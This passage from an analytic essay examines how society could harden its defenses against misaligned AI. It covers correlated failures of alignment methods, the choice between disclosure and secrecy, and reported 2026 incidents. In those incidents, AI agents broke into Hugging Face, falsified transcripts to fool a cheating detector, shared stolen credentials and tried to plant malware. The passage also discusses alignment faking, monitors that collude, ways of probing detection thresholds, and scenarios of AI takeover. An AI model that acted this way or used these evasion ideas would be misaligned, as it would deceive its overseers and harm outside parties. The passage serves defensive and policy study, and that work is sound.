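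A company that adds AI agents to check its payments could easily make that mistake, because an agent takes minutes to set up but may take months of observation to understand. Each agent that can change records is also a potential insider threat. If the agents are copies of one model, they could all turn out to be threats at once.

### Whether alignment methods fail together

AI developers also rely on layers of defense. A model that pursued harmful goals might have got past several methods meant to align it with its developers' intentions, and those methods can share weaknesses too. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate why this matters with ten methods that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if their failures always coincided.

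Dung and Mai compared seven methods against seven conditions under which a method might fail. Three of the methods are cheap and fit easily into companies' existing training. One has people rate a model's answers and trains the model to produce answers they rate highly. Another uses ratings from an AI model that follows written principles. The third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model, in the hope that the stronger model will outperform its supervisor.

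These three share five of the seven weaknesses. All may fail in the following conditions:

- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- A model learns early in training to pretend that it is aligned.
- Later training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more broadly.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- A model behaves well in training but generalizes from it in a dangerous way.

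So a company that uses all three has less protection than the number of methods suggests. More expensive or less developed methods have different weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. This might expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned, but the debaters could collude. Representation engineering changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Collusion doesn't affect it, but a model that learned to deceive early enough might trick it. Dung and Mai suggest combining the two, although both remain vulnerable to dangerous generalization.

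Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory. They judged which conditions could defeat each method but didn't estimate how often those conditions occur. Two methods that share five rare weaknesses might fail together less often than two that share a single frequent one.

### Do social defenses fail for different reasons?

Dung and Mai left monitoring, governance and wider social measures out of their comparison, but they call these measures promising additions because they differ so much from the methods studied. The case for hardening society as a defense against misaligned AI depends on a stronger claim, that social defenses fail for different reasons than alignment training does and therefore add protection even when they are weak.

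The chance of harm is the chance that alignment training fails, multiplied by the chance that the social defenses then fail. If training has a 1% chance of producing a model that tries to manipulate a bank, and the bank's defenses stop 30% of attempts, those defenses reduce the chance of harm from 1% to 0.7%, even though they fail most of the time.

However, the 30% has to apply to the cases in which training has failed. A bank can tell from its records how often it stops ordinary criminals, but a model that had got past its developers' safeguards might be much better at deceiving people. If the bank stopped only 3% of that model's attempts, the chance of harm would fall from 1% to 0.97%.

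Some social defenses seem to fail for different reasons. Training a model to write insecure code may change how it behaves, but it doesn't raise a bank's payment limit. In AISI's July test, alignment training had not stopped Mythos 5 from trying to plant malware, but running the code in a sandbox exposed the attempt. This is only one case, but it is consistent with the claim that these defenses fail for different reasons.

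Other social defenses depend on the same human judgment used to train the model. When people rate a model's answers, the model can learn to win approval it doesn't deserve, and what works on the raters may also work on the second approver at a bank. Media literacy has the same problem because it relies on people recognizing bad arguments. Callbacks and payment limits rely much less on judgment.

A model that pretends to be aligned during a developer's tests could also behave well during a customer's six-month trial. A bank that gives an AI agent more authority as the agent builds a good record is therefore vulnerable to the same deception as the developer. The bank would be safer keeping the strictest limits however good the agent's record is.

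Defenses can fail together because of causes outside the model, such as competition. One of Dung and Mai's seven conditions is that companies may be unwilling to use the safest methods if these produce less capable systems. The pressure that leads companies to drop slow human checks could therefore weaken alignment training at the same time. A sudden jump in AI capability could similarly outpace both training methods and the institutions that need time to change their rules.

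So the claim is more plausible for limits and independent confirmation than for training and warnings. It would be false for a particular set of defenses if they stopped almost no attempts by models that alignment training had failed to correct. A red team could check this by testing models with known alignment failures against a consenting company and comparing the results with those of human fraudsters. If the company caught a third of the humans and hardly any of the models, its fraud record would be very little evidence of how well it was protected against misaligned AI. The claim would also be false where the AI system had an equally good route that bypassed people.

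Hardening could also make developers careless, which would cancel its benefit. In the example with a 1% risk, the bank's defenses reduced the chance of harm to 0.7%. If developers relied on those defenses and released models with a 1.4% chance of misalignment, the chance of harm would return to about 1% (1.4% × 0.7). Under an IAEA rule, nuclear plant operators may not use accident management plans to excuse design flaws. An equivalent rule for AI would require developers to show that a model is safe enough without counting on anyone else's defenses.

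## Disclosure or secrecy

A red team that finds a weakness in a bank's defenses against manipulation has to decide whom to tell. If it publishes the finding, other banks can check for the same weakness and fix it, but thieves can look for it too. Telling only the affected bank keeps the finding from thieves, but also from other banks. The same choice arises with a company's fraud rules, experiments on how well AI persuades people, and reports of AI agents attacking outsiders.

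### Kerckhoffs's principle and its limits

Discussions of disclosure usually start with a rule about ciphers. Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) lists six requirements for a military field cipher. One is that the method must cause no trouble if the enemy obtains it. Only the key, a short piece of information that the correspondents agree on, has to stay secret. Kerckhoffs also wanted them to be able to remember the key without notes and change it whenever they liked. An army can't hide a method that thousands of soldiers use, and replacing the method takes a long time, while replacing a key takes minutes.

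Passkeys fit this principle well. Anybody can read how they work, and a thief still needs the private key.

Engineers often shorten the principle to "no security through obscurity," which goes further than Kerckhoffs did. He said a system should stay secure if its design became known, but he didn't tell designers to reveal it. The principle also depends on having a key that can be changed. A clerk's habit of approving anything marked "urgent" has no such key, and a company that learns that thieves know about the habit can't change it overnight.

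### Who gains from disclosure

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire began with two sayings that seem to conflict: "there is no security through obscurity," from programmers, and "loose lips sink ships," from wartime posters. Both can be right, because disclosure affects attackers and defenders separately, and either effect can be large or small.

| | Defenders gain little | Defenders gain a lot |
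|---|---|---|
| **Attackers gain little** | Facts that everyone already has, such as a street map | Open-source code, where outside readers find and fix errors |
| **Attackers gain a lot** | Military plans, which are best kept secret | Details of a current threat, which are best shared only with trusted defenders |

In Swire's model, hiding a defense works best when it is likely to stop the first attack, attacks are rare, attackers learn little from each attempt and don't share what they learn, and the defender can change the defense before the next attempt. A pit hidden under leaves may stop the first soldier to cross a field, but the others will walk around it. Attackers probe popular software thousands of times a day and share what they find, so they soon discover its hidden features.

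In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020) asked whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. Publication helps attackers less if they already know the finding or would soon work it out, or if they lack the skill and resources to use it. It helps defenders more if somebody will work on a fix, an effective fix is possible, and the fix reaches those who need it. They concluded that disclosing software flaws often favors defenders, but that nobody should assume the same about AI research.

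A made-up example shows how much these factors matter. Suppose thieves exploit a weakness at two companies a month, and nobody fixes it while it stays secret. After publication, more thieves try it, at 20 companies a month, but they fail at companies that have installed the fix. Publication then reduces thefts only if the fix reaches more than 90% of companies. If most thieves already knew about the weakness, and publication raised attempts only from ten a month to 12, the fix would have to reach just over one company in six.

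### Why people are harder to patch than software

A software fix is copied exactly to every computer that installs it, but people have to learn one at a time, they forget, and new employees arrive untrained. Employers may also want to keep the trait that makes a clerk vulnerable, since trusting colleagues and hurrying to help them is usually part of doing the job well. Phishing training barely lowered clicks at UC San Diego Health, so similar training would fall far short of stopping 90% of attempts.

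Weaknesses are easier to fix in institutions than in people. Singapore's 12-hour wait for new digital tokens protects even bank customers who have never heard of it. Publishing a human weakness therefore does more good when an institution can respond with a rule than when it can only offer advice.

Transluce, a nonprofit lab that tests AI systems, makes a related distinction in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which classes a flaw as a security vulnerability only if, among other conditions, a specific technical fix exists and is feasible. Transluce generally tells the developer about such flaws before telling the public. It puts most problems with model behavior in a separate category. The distinction also makes sense for human weaknesses, because a waiting period is useful only if someone can act on the problem during it. For example, if researchers found that people trust a calm voice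 too readily, withholding the finding for three months would not make people less trusting.

### What changes when the opponent is an AI system

An AI system may know anything that people have published, either from its training data or by looking it up. This mattered in the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents read the paper describing their test and concluded that the automated scorer would search their transcripts for signs of cheating. They put a lot of work into tampering with those transcripts, and about 7% of the ones METR evaluated contained small falsifications. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have submitted their illegitimate answers and passed without tampering. Reading about a way of detecting cheating led them to waste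 time hiding their cheating, but didn't deter them from it.

Copies of a model can also share what one of them learns. OpenAI describes an agent that found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the agents' message board for others to use. Human thieves trade tips too, but they have reasons to keep some from their rivals. Suppose a hidden check catches everyone who doesn't know about it and nobody who does. It could catch 100 fraudsters who never speak to each other, but it might catch only one of 100 agents that share a log. Catching that one would still be enough if it led somebody to shut down the other 99.

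Defenders may even give their secrets to the opponent. A security manager who asks an AI assistant to draft the company's fraud rules has shown it the rules. An assistant that reads the company's mail may also learn when the next planted test payment is due. Kerckhoffs's preference for keys that people can remember without notes is useful here too. A company can agree on a few secrets in person and keep others on a system that its AI agents can't read, but if it hides everything from the agents, it won't get much use out of them.

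Researchers who publish tests for AI models have tried a compromise. BIG-bench, a large public collection of such tests, includes a unique string of characters so that developers can find the files and leave them out of training data. This works only if developers cooperate, and it doesn't stop an agent from looking up the test while taking it.

All this makes secrecy more attractive than it would be against ordinary criminals, but secrecy also has drawbacks. People can't prepare for a trick they have never heard of, and a company that keeps its failures secret avoids criticism that might have led it to fix them. Disclosure can also help trace an attack to its source. Hugging Face announced on July 16, 2026, that its systems had been broken into, and on July 20 OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents, partly because Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI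 found in the agents' files.

OpenAI made a public announcement the next day. Anthropic started searching its own records on July 23 because of that announcement and had identified its first three incidents by July 24. Two of the affected organizations might never have found out about the intrusions if Hugging Face and OpenAI had kept quiet.

Information can also fail to reach the people who need it within a company. In late May, some OpenAI staff saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or its significance.

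### Callback rules, code words, thresholds and test results

A company loses almost nothing by announcing that it confirms every change to a supplier's account number by phone, because a thief who knows the rule still has to take over the supplier's phone line or alter the phone number in the company's records. Suppliers will expect the call and won't be offended by it, and some thieves may decide not to try. A misaligned AI might respond by targeting the contact records, so the company should secure those first. It also shouldn't reveal gaps, such as nobody making the calls in August, until it has fixed them.

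A code word is a key in Kerckhoffs's sense. In December 2024 the FBI advised families to agree on a secret word for verifying each other's identity, since criminals can now imitate a relative's voice. The advice can be public, but the word has to stay secret, which is difficult. A frightened grandparent may tell the impostor the word. An AI assistant that transcribes the family's calls would record it the first time anyone used it, so the family should pick a new one after each use. In a company, more people would have to know the word, and one of them would probably put it in an e-mail. Calling back is better there because it doesn't depend on a shared secret.

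Publishing detection thresholds is harder to justify. American banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and because the figure is public, some people split their deposits to stay below it. Congress made this a crime, and banks look for it, so the rule is still useful. No similar law prohibits splitting transfers to avoid a bank's own fraud filter, and customers gain little from knowing that the bank reviews transfers above, say, $8,000.

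But the bank may not be able to keep the threshold secret. If it is somewhere between zero and $16,000, each test payment can halve the range, so four would narrow it to $1,000. Copies of a model that share results would need to do this only once. The bank can respond by moving the threshold every week, or by also reviewing a random sample of smaller payments, so that old test results become unreliable. Auditors and regulators should still see the rules, because a secret filter may be ineffective or unfair and customers would have no way to tell.

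AISI revealed similar information in August when it reported that traffic through the anonymity network Tor had set off its alarm. A future agent could read this and avoid Tor. But AISI was already adding monitoring that follows each test as it runs, so the information would soon be less useful to an agent. Other organizations could still learn from the gap in AISI's monitoring.

Researchers who run persuasion experiments can separate the results that mostly help defenders from those that mostly help manipulators. Defenders need to know how large the effects are, and whether a label or a slower pace reduces them. A model trained to pick the most persuasive reply, or a large collection of replies that worked, is more useful to manipulators. Withholding the average effects as well would do little to stop manipulators, because advertisers and political campaigns already test their messages on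 thousands of people, and an AI system that talks to millions could learn what works from its own conversations. Without published experiments, lawmakers might keep believing that telling people they are talking to an AI protects them from being persuaded.

### What AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI published

An incident report can contain all these kinds of information, so the organization publishing it has to decide part by part what to disclose. In summer 2026, the three organizations each published a first account quickly. AISI published one a week after its alarm, with a 35-page technical report that, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, lists five factors that may have contributed. Anthropic published its account three days after notifying the organizations its models had attacked. OpenAI (2026) updated its first statement on July 28 and 29 and published a 37-page technical report on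 August 26.

| | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Number of runs and unauthorized actions for each model involved; a summary of one agent's reasoning; its own mistakes | Names of the software project and its maintainer |
| Anthropic | An account of each incident; the name of its testing partner; a promise of one lightly redacted transcript | Names of the affected organizations; the other transcripts |
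| OpenAI | A detailed timeline; the software flaws involved; warnings it had missed | Its instructions to the agents; code; the agents' actual messages; the name of one affected company |

Withholding victims' names makes sense, because a name could lead other attackers to a maintainer or company with weak defenses, and defenders elsewhere can learn from the attack without it. But this protection doesn't last long if the attack happened in public. AISI didn't name the software project, but the argument over the code had taken place on an open web page, and Demir later spoke to Reuters.

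Before publishing, all three also told some of the outsiders involved. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the users it had contacted. OpenAI reported flaws to JFrog, which makes the file-sharing software its agents had exploited, and helped test the patches. Such advance notice is normal for software flaws. Demir and the maintainer instead needed to be told that the two friendly accounts belonged to an AI agent.

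OpenAI had less reason to withhold its instructions to the agents, which would probably be of little use to an attacker. Forlini and IST both point out that the prompts are missing, and IST says that seeing them would help distinguish a model's own behavior from the effects of badly specified instructions. OpenAI's report also omitted the agents' messages, although its staff had shown examples at a security conference three weeks earlier. Omitting those examples did nothing more to hinder attackers, and it made the report harder to check.

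Whether to publish transcripts is a harder decision because they can expose a victim's systems, but they also let outsiders test a company's interpretation. Anthropic's interpretation needed such testing, since in September the company withdrew its July claim about what the models had believed.

Companies that report their own failures also care how they look. Pinsent Masons mentions that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the models' power. One could equally suspect a company of leaving out the worst parts. A company's own account can't rule out either possibility, which is a good reason to let outsiders examine the evidence.

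### What outside evaluators may publish

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish their evidence and conclusions. This resembles Swire's advice to share dangerous details only with trusted defenders. How much the public learns then depends on what the evaluators are allowed to say.

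When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack in August, OpenAI set the dates METR could examine and had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts in the public version. METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. It stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions.

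METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also says that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its judgment calls in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. No redaction rule can remove that pressure, because investigators depend on companies to invite them.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto their conclusions. It can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

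Redaction rights haven't stopped METR from disagreeing with Anthropic in public. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said it was plausible that the models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from that review too, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

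Readers still have to take the missing evidence on trust. A House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic in November about the redactions in METR's report on AI research at the company. In a December 4 letter, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the missing information, saying it was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. The concern about other developers is a good reason not to publish the information, but a weaker reason to withhold it from a parliamentary committee, which can take evidence in private.

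OpenAI's terms vary between evaluators. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for Apollo, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

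In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the project. The right has already proved useful. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December, Apollo was saying publicly that OpenAI had narrowed the project. The limits might leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users, and readers who know this won't take an inconclusive report as reassurance.

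Transluce accepted a restriction that matters more for the public. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings. An internal-only model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, so Transluce could discover a similar danger and be unable to warn the people at risk. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model used in that attack either.

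NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think OpenAI's program falls far short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised.

### Standard reports and planned delays

IST notes that the summer's disclosures varied in detail, with AISI's the most comprehensive, and asks what a standard disclosure form should look like. In 2025, the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, proposed a common framework for AI incident reports. A standard form would make incidents easier to compare and omissions more obvious, since a company that left something out would have to leave a box empty.

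People who design defenses against manipulation need to know what the AI system asked people for, how many people it approached, how many gave in and how many reported it. A general reporting form might not ask for all of this. A report that one maintainer refused is much more informative if it also gives the number of maintainers the agent tried. The form should also ask which defense stopped the attempt, and whether that defense would probably have worked again.

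Thorough reports take time. METR wants independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. METR suggests that narrower first investigations could establish the basic facts sooner. A first report should be clearly marked as provisional, since companies' early explanations can turn out to be wrong.

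Evaluators should withhold some details until defenders have had time to act. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If the company fixes it in time, the team usually waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix. The deadline matters as much as the delay, because a company that could postpone publication forever would have less reason to hurry. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also call for time to fix problems before publication. For findings about manipulation, evaluators could set a deadline before publishing the details if a bank or website can change a rule to protect people, and publish a general warning at once if nobody can.

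California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to a state office, usually within 15 days. The reports are confidential, which may make companies more willing to include embarrassing details. From 2027 the office must also publish an anonymized summary every year, but that would come too late for a software maintainer if an AI agent tried the same trick on them a week after the incident. The office could send likely targets a short warning within days, describing what the agent asked for and which check exposed it, without naming the company or the victim.

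## How far hardening holds as AI systems become more capable

A warning about one AI agent's trick helps other software maintainers only if the next agent tries something similar. More capable systems will probably carry out familiar tricks better and find some that nobody has warned about. Some researchers expect ordinary institutions to keep up, while others think an AI system could soon become so capable that no defense against manipulation would make much difference.

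### Many defenses or a single chokepoint

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect institutions to keep up with AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect its largest effects to take decades. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing, but they distinguish capability from power, the ability to change the world. People who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything, often assume that such a system would gain power whatever anyone did, so they concentrate on giving it safe goals. Narayanan and Kapoor focus instead on keeping power away from it, for example through audits, restricted access and reversible actions.

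Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of the protection has to lie outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive e-mail can't distinguish marketing from phishing, because only the attacker knows the rest of the plan. Defenders do better to work where the e-mail arrives, with filters, safer browsers and staff training. Narayanan and Kapoor then claim that all such defenses will also protect against misaligned AI. This is more convincing for the financial controls they mention than for staff training, which has done little even against human fraudsters.

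"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks it discusses, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could establish whether it is. Astronomers faced a similar kind of uncertainty in early 2025, when they gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The 2% reflected uncertainty about the asteroid's path, which further measurements resolved.

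Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason for doubt is that organizations test a system on minor work before trusting it with anything important. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run a factory. This is a good argument about systems that misunderstand instructions, but it is weaker for a system that behaves well until it has more authority. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on. The argument also assumes that organizations act on early failures. Some of OpenAI's staff saw warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't hear of them in time.

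In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote another essay on the subject for the Knight First Amendment Institute, responding to the journalist Derek Thompson's argument that AI's dangers justify extraordinary government restrictions. They object that limiting who can obtain powerful AI relies on a single chokepoint. One breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could defeat it, leaving a society that had relied on it with few other defenses. Resilience spreads defenses across many institutions, so no single failure removes them all.

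Kapoor and Narayanan's precedent is the early internet, when teenagers could take down major shopping sites. The lasting response was better software, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, and nobody had to restrict access to computers. They concede that the transition was painful and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now. But they think restrictions on AI can gain only a few months, because publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

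A few months may still help a bank that needs the time to change its procedures. Some models that might cause harm are also unavailable to the public. No outside defender could have practiced against the internal OpenAI model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Kapoor and Narayanan partly allow for this, since they say testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. Hardening and a modest chokepoint can therefore work together.

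### Defenders with AI of their own

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, defends hardening in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a widely read scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In the scenario's pessimistic ending, a misaligned AI wins the trust of governments and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin expects slower AI progress but accepts the scenario's pace for the sake of argument. He objects that one AI acquires almost unlimited powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve, even in a world that has cured aging by 2029.

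Buterin considers each of the AI's weapons in turn. Against a biological attack, cleaner indoor air might reduce the spread of a disease by a factor of 4, rapid testing by a factor of 3, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5, for a combined 18-fold reduction. A disease that normally passed from each patient to 15 others would then pass to fewer than one on average, and would die out. Against hacking, software developers could use AI to find flaws in their programs before releasing them.

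Persuasion matters in this scenario because an AI could make all the other defenses useless by convincing people that they didn't need them. Buterin hopes for a more fragmented media landscape, which would be harder for one AI to dominate. He also thinks people should have AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them. An app in Taiwan already checks messages on the user's phone for suspicious links and rumors. With a much stronger version, a person facing a super-persuader would have help from an AI almost as capable as the persuader.

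This proposal depends on transfer too. Buterin points out that companies can develop such assistants by selling protection against scams. Giving assistants to everyone would take too long on the scenario's timetable, so politicians, civil servants and key programmers should get them first.

An assistant like this could help the accounts clerk by noticing that a caller's story conflicts with last month's contract and suggesting a call to the supplier's known number. It could also read as fast as a manipulative AI writes, which a clerk can't do. But the argument depends heavily on the assistant being loyal, because it would have to see the clerk's messages and win the clerk's trust, and a misaligned assistant with both would be in an excellent position to manipulate the clerk.

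Buterin argues that an AI that already held a powerful position might decide not to risk an attack if it had a high chance of even partly failing. He doesn't claim that people would win a war against such an AI, and he says defense becomes unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else.

### Unlisted routes and untrustworthy guards

Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, reposted Buterin's essay with comments. In the discussion that followed among researchers, Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI alignment, objected to going through the weapons one by one. He argued that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any that people had thought of, so showing that three known methods might fail is little evidence of whether it would succeed.

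No list of defenses can answer this objection, because one can always suppose there is another route. The objection also depends on the assumption that the AI is vastly more capable than humans. Chess programs beat the best human players with moves those players didn't foresee, but Narayanan and Kapoor think chess is a misleading guide to most of life. They argue that persuasion depends so much on chance and on the other person that skilled humans are already close to the limit. If that is right, even a very intelligent system might fail to persuade a particular bank officer, though it could still find a route that didn't involve the officer.

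Demski adds that AI would produce the defensive technology in this scenario. If the strongest systems were misaligned and allied with each other, they could fail to produce the technology that might stop them, or produce a poor version of it.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, makes a similar reply about the loyal assistants. In the pessimistic ending, nobody knows how to make an AI loyal to anyone, although the leading company believes it does. No rival has a trustworthy AI that is nearly as capable. The leading Chinese company has raced just as hard, so its AI is misaligned too, and American officials wouldn't trust an assistant it had built anyway.

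Kokotajlo also doubts that protecting potential victims is always the best policy. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armor wouldn't be practical. Kokotajlo would rather make sure that the most powerful AI systems are aligned, and thinks it might be acceptable if weaker ones weren't.

Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might improve, suggested a way for a company's employees to notice if an AI was sabotaging people's defenses. They could ask the AI and a group of human experts for the most promising projects, then compare the lists. It would be suspicious if the AI had missed an excellent idea. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could run plenty of impressive projects and neglect only the ones that mattered. Because experts disagree about priorities, the gaps would look like reasonable differences of opinion.

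Davidson's test seems more promising for fraud prevention than for new technology. Banks already know that callbacks and payment limits work, so an AI adviser that recommended dropping them would stand out. But the test would miss an adviser that recommended keeping these checks and didn't mention a new weakness.

Having several powerful AI systems might not help either. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, expected misaligned systems to be able to cooperate against people and divide the gains. Davidson asked why they wouldn't cooperate with people instead, since one system could report the others and people can use contracts and courts to make their own promises believable. Finnveden doubted that people would offer enough, or that people could tell which system was lying once all the systems were far more capable than humans.

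Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of halting the development of superintelligence, asked why, if defensive AI naturally keeps ahead of harmful AI, nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. The example shows that a defense can be possible and still arrive late. Fraud is a more favorable case because banks lose money to it and will pay for protection.

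### The gap, trustworthy help and time

These researchers disagree mostly about how far ahead the strongest AI will get, whether defenders will have comparable AI they can trust, and how much time there is.

In a 2024 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained that the ratio between the leading AI and the others stays the same if all of them improve exponentially at the same rate, but grows if progress is faster than exponential. For example, if defenders' AI is six months behind an attacker's and capability, however one measures it, doubles every six months, the attacker's AI is twice as capable. If capability starts doubling every month, the same six-month delay makes the attacker's AI 64 times as capable (2⁶).

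AI Futures Project, which produced the AI 2027 scenario, expects something like that acceleration. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group says it thinks AI will start improving itself in a continuing loop within two to ten years, and that this will overturn Narayanan and Kapoor's judgments about what AI can't do. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, by Lifland, Larsen and colleagues from both camps, reports that AI Futures Project expects rapid acceleration once AI automates AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual growth. The experience of fraud departments can't settle this disagreement, because they have never faced an opponent that improved so quickly.

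Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, 2026) that a much more intelligent attacker could predict the defender's strategy and use moves the defender didn't know existed. But he adds that if intelligence depends on computing power, and well-intentioned people have most of it and use it wisely, many contests could favor the defender.

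More computing power helps defenders only if the AI running on it works for them. Barak describes the failures of current models as "bounded misalignment": the models misread instructions, cheat or go too far, but their actions still relate to their task, and they don't secretly pursue an unrelated goal. If so, a company can use one AI to watch another, because the two won't share a hidden plan. Barak doesn't rule out that more capable models will start to scheme.

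The attack on Hugging Face is consistent with this description. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) quotes an agent that had recognized the attack as outside its intended task but was still trying to finish its assignment: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." However, an AI monitor that went along with its peers so easily would be little use. Buying the monitor from another developer may not solve this. Demski notes that even hundreds of AI companies would use similar methods and data, which could make their systems fail in the same ways.

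Kokotajlo fears that defenders would lose if their AI were six months behind during a period of very rapid progress. Davidson replies that a takeover and building physical defenses would both take years, so a six-month delay would matter less. Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that slower AI progress would leave more room for defense.

Defenses against manipulation can be faster to introduce than air filters, since a company can adopt a callback rule in a week. Changing a country's habits takes much longer, which Kapoor and Narayanan blame partly on government. Resilience requires legislators, agencies and local institutions to work together, and they think the United States is bad at that. Restricting a few AI companies looks easier because the president can often act alone.

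### Weaker, comparable and far stronger deceivers

How much hardening can help depends on how capable an AI system is compared with the people hardening is meant to stop, such as experienced con artists.

Most existing defenses should help against a system that deceives people less well than a con artist. Its stories contain mistakes, so people become suspicious and report many of its attempts. The main danger is volume, because a poor deceiver that contacts a million people may still fool some of them. Filters, account limits and quick reporting are useful against this. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also strongest for such a system, since it is likely to reveal its faults before anyone gives it much authority.

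A system about as good as the best con artists would be harder to stop than any one of them, because it could keep thousands of long deceptions going at once without getting tired or confusing the stories. Training people to notice something odd would do little against it. Confirming requests through another channel, limiting payments and testing code don't require anyone to see through the lie, so they would still work as long as the system couldn't control them. Loyal AI assistants would be most valuable at this level of capability, since one slightly weaker than the attacker could still check facts for a person who didn't have time.

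These defenses might also deter such a system from trying, because it would face real risks of failure and exposure. Buterin's point about deterrence would apply if the system had something to lose. Hardening could make the greatest difference in this range of capability, because good defenses would often let an institution resist manipulation that would otherwise succeed.

Nobody can say with confidence which defenses would hold against a far stronger system. Persuasion doesn't work on software that enforces a payment limit, but the system might find a flaw in the software, earn the money legally, or convince a government to change the law. Carlsmith thinks hardening the world against superintelligence would very plausibly require superhuman help.

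Hardening could still help before a system became that capable. A weaker version might need money, accounts or access from outsiders to become more powerful, and a failed attempt to get them could alert its developers. That benefit disappears if the system can become far more powerful inside a laboratory without outside help. The warning also does little good if the developers see it and carry on.

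### Where AI systems stand in late 2026

The ranges apply to particular skills, because a system may be very good at one part of a deception and poor at another. Late-2026 systems are uneven in this way.

| Skill | Compared with skilled human deceivers or persuaders |
|---|---|
| Changing opinions in a short text conversation | Better than elite debaters, but about equal when limited to a debater's pace |
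| Getting a stranger to approve something harmful | Worse, in the best-documented real attempt |
| Keeping up a deception for months | Unknown, as nobody has reported an attempt |
| Making many attempts at once | Far better |

The real attempt in the table, which Demir exposed in AISI's July test, was part of a short exercise, so it is weak evidence of what a system could do with months to prepare. Published experiments also tend to use publicly available models, and AI companies may have more capable ones.

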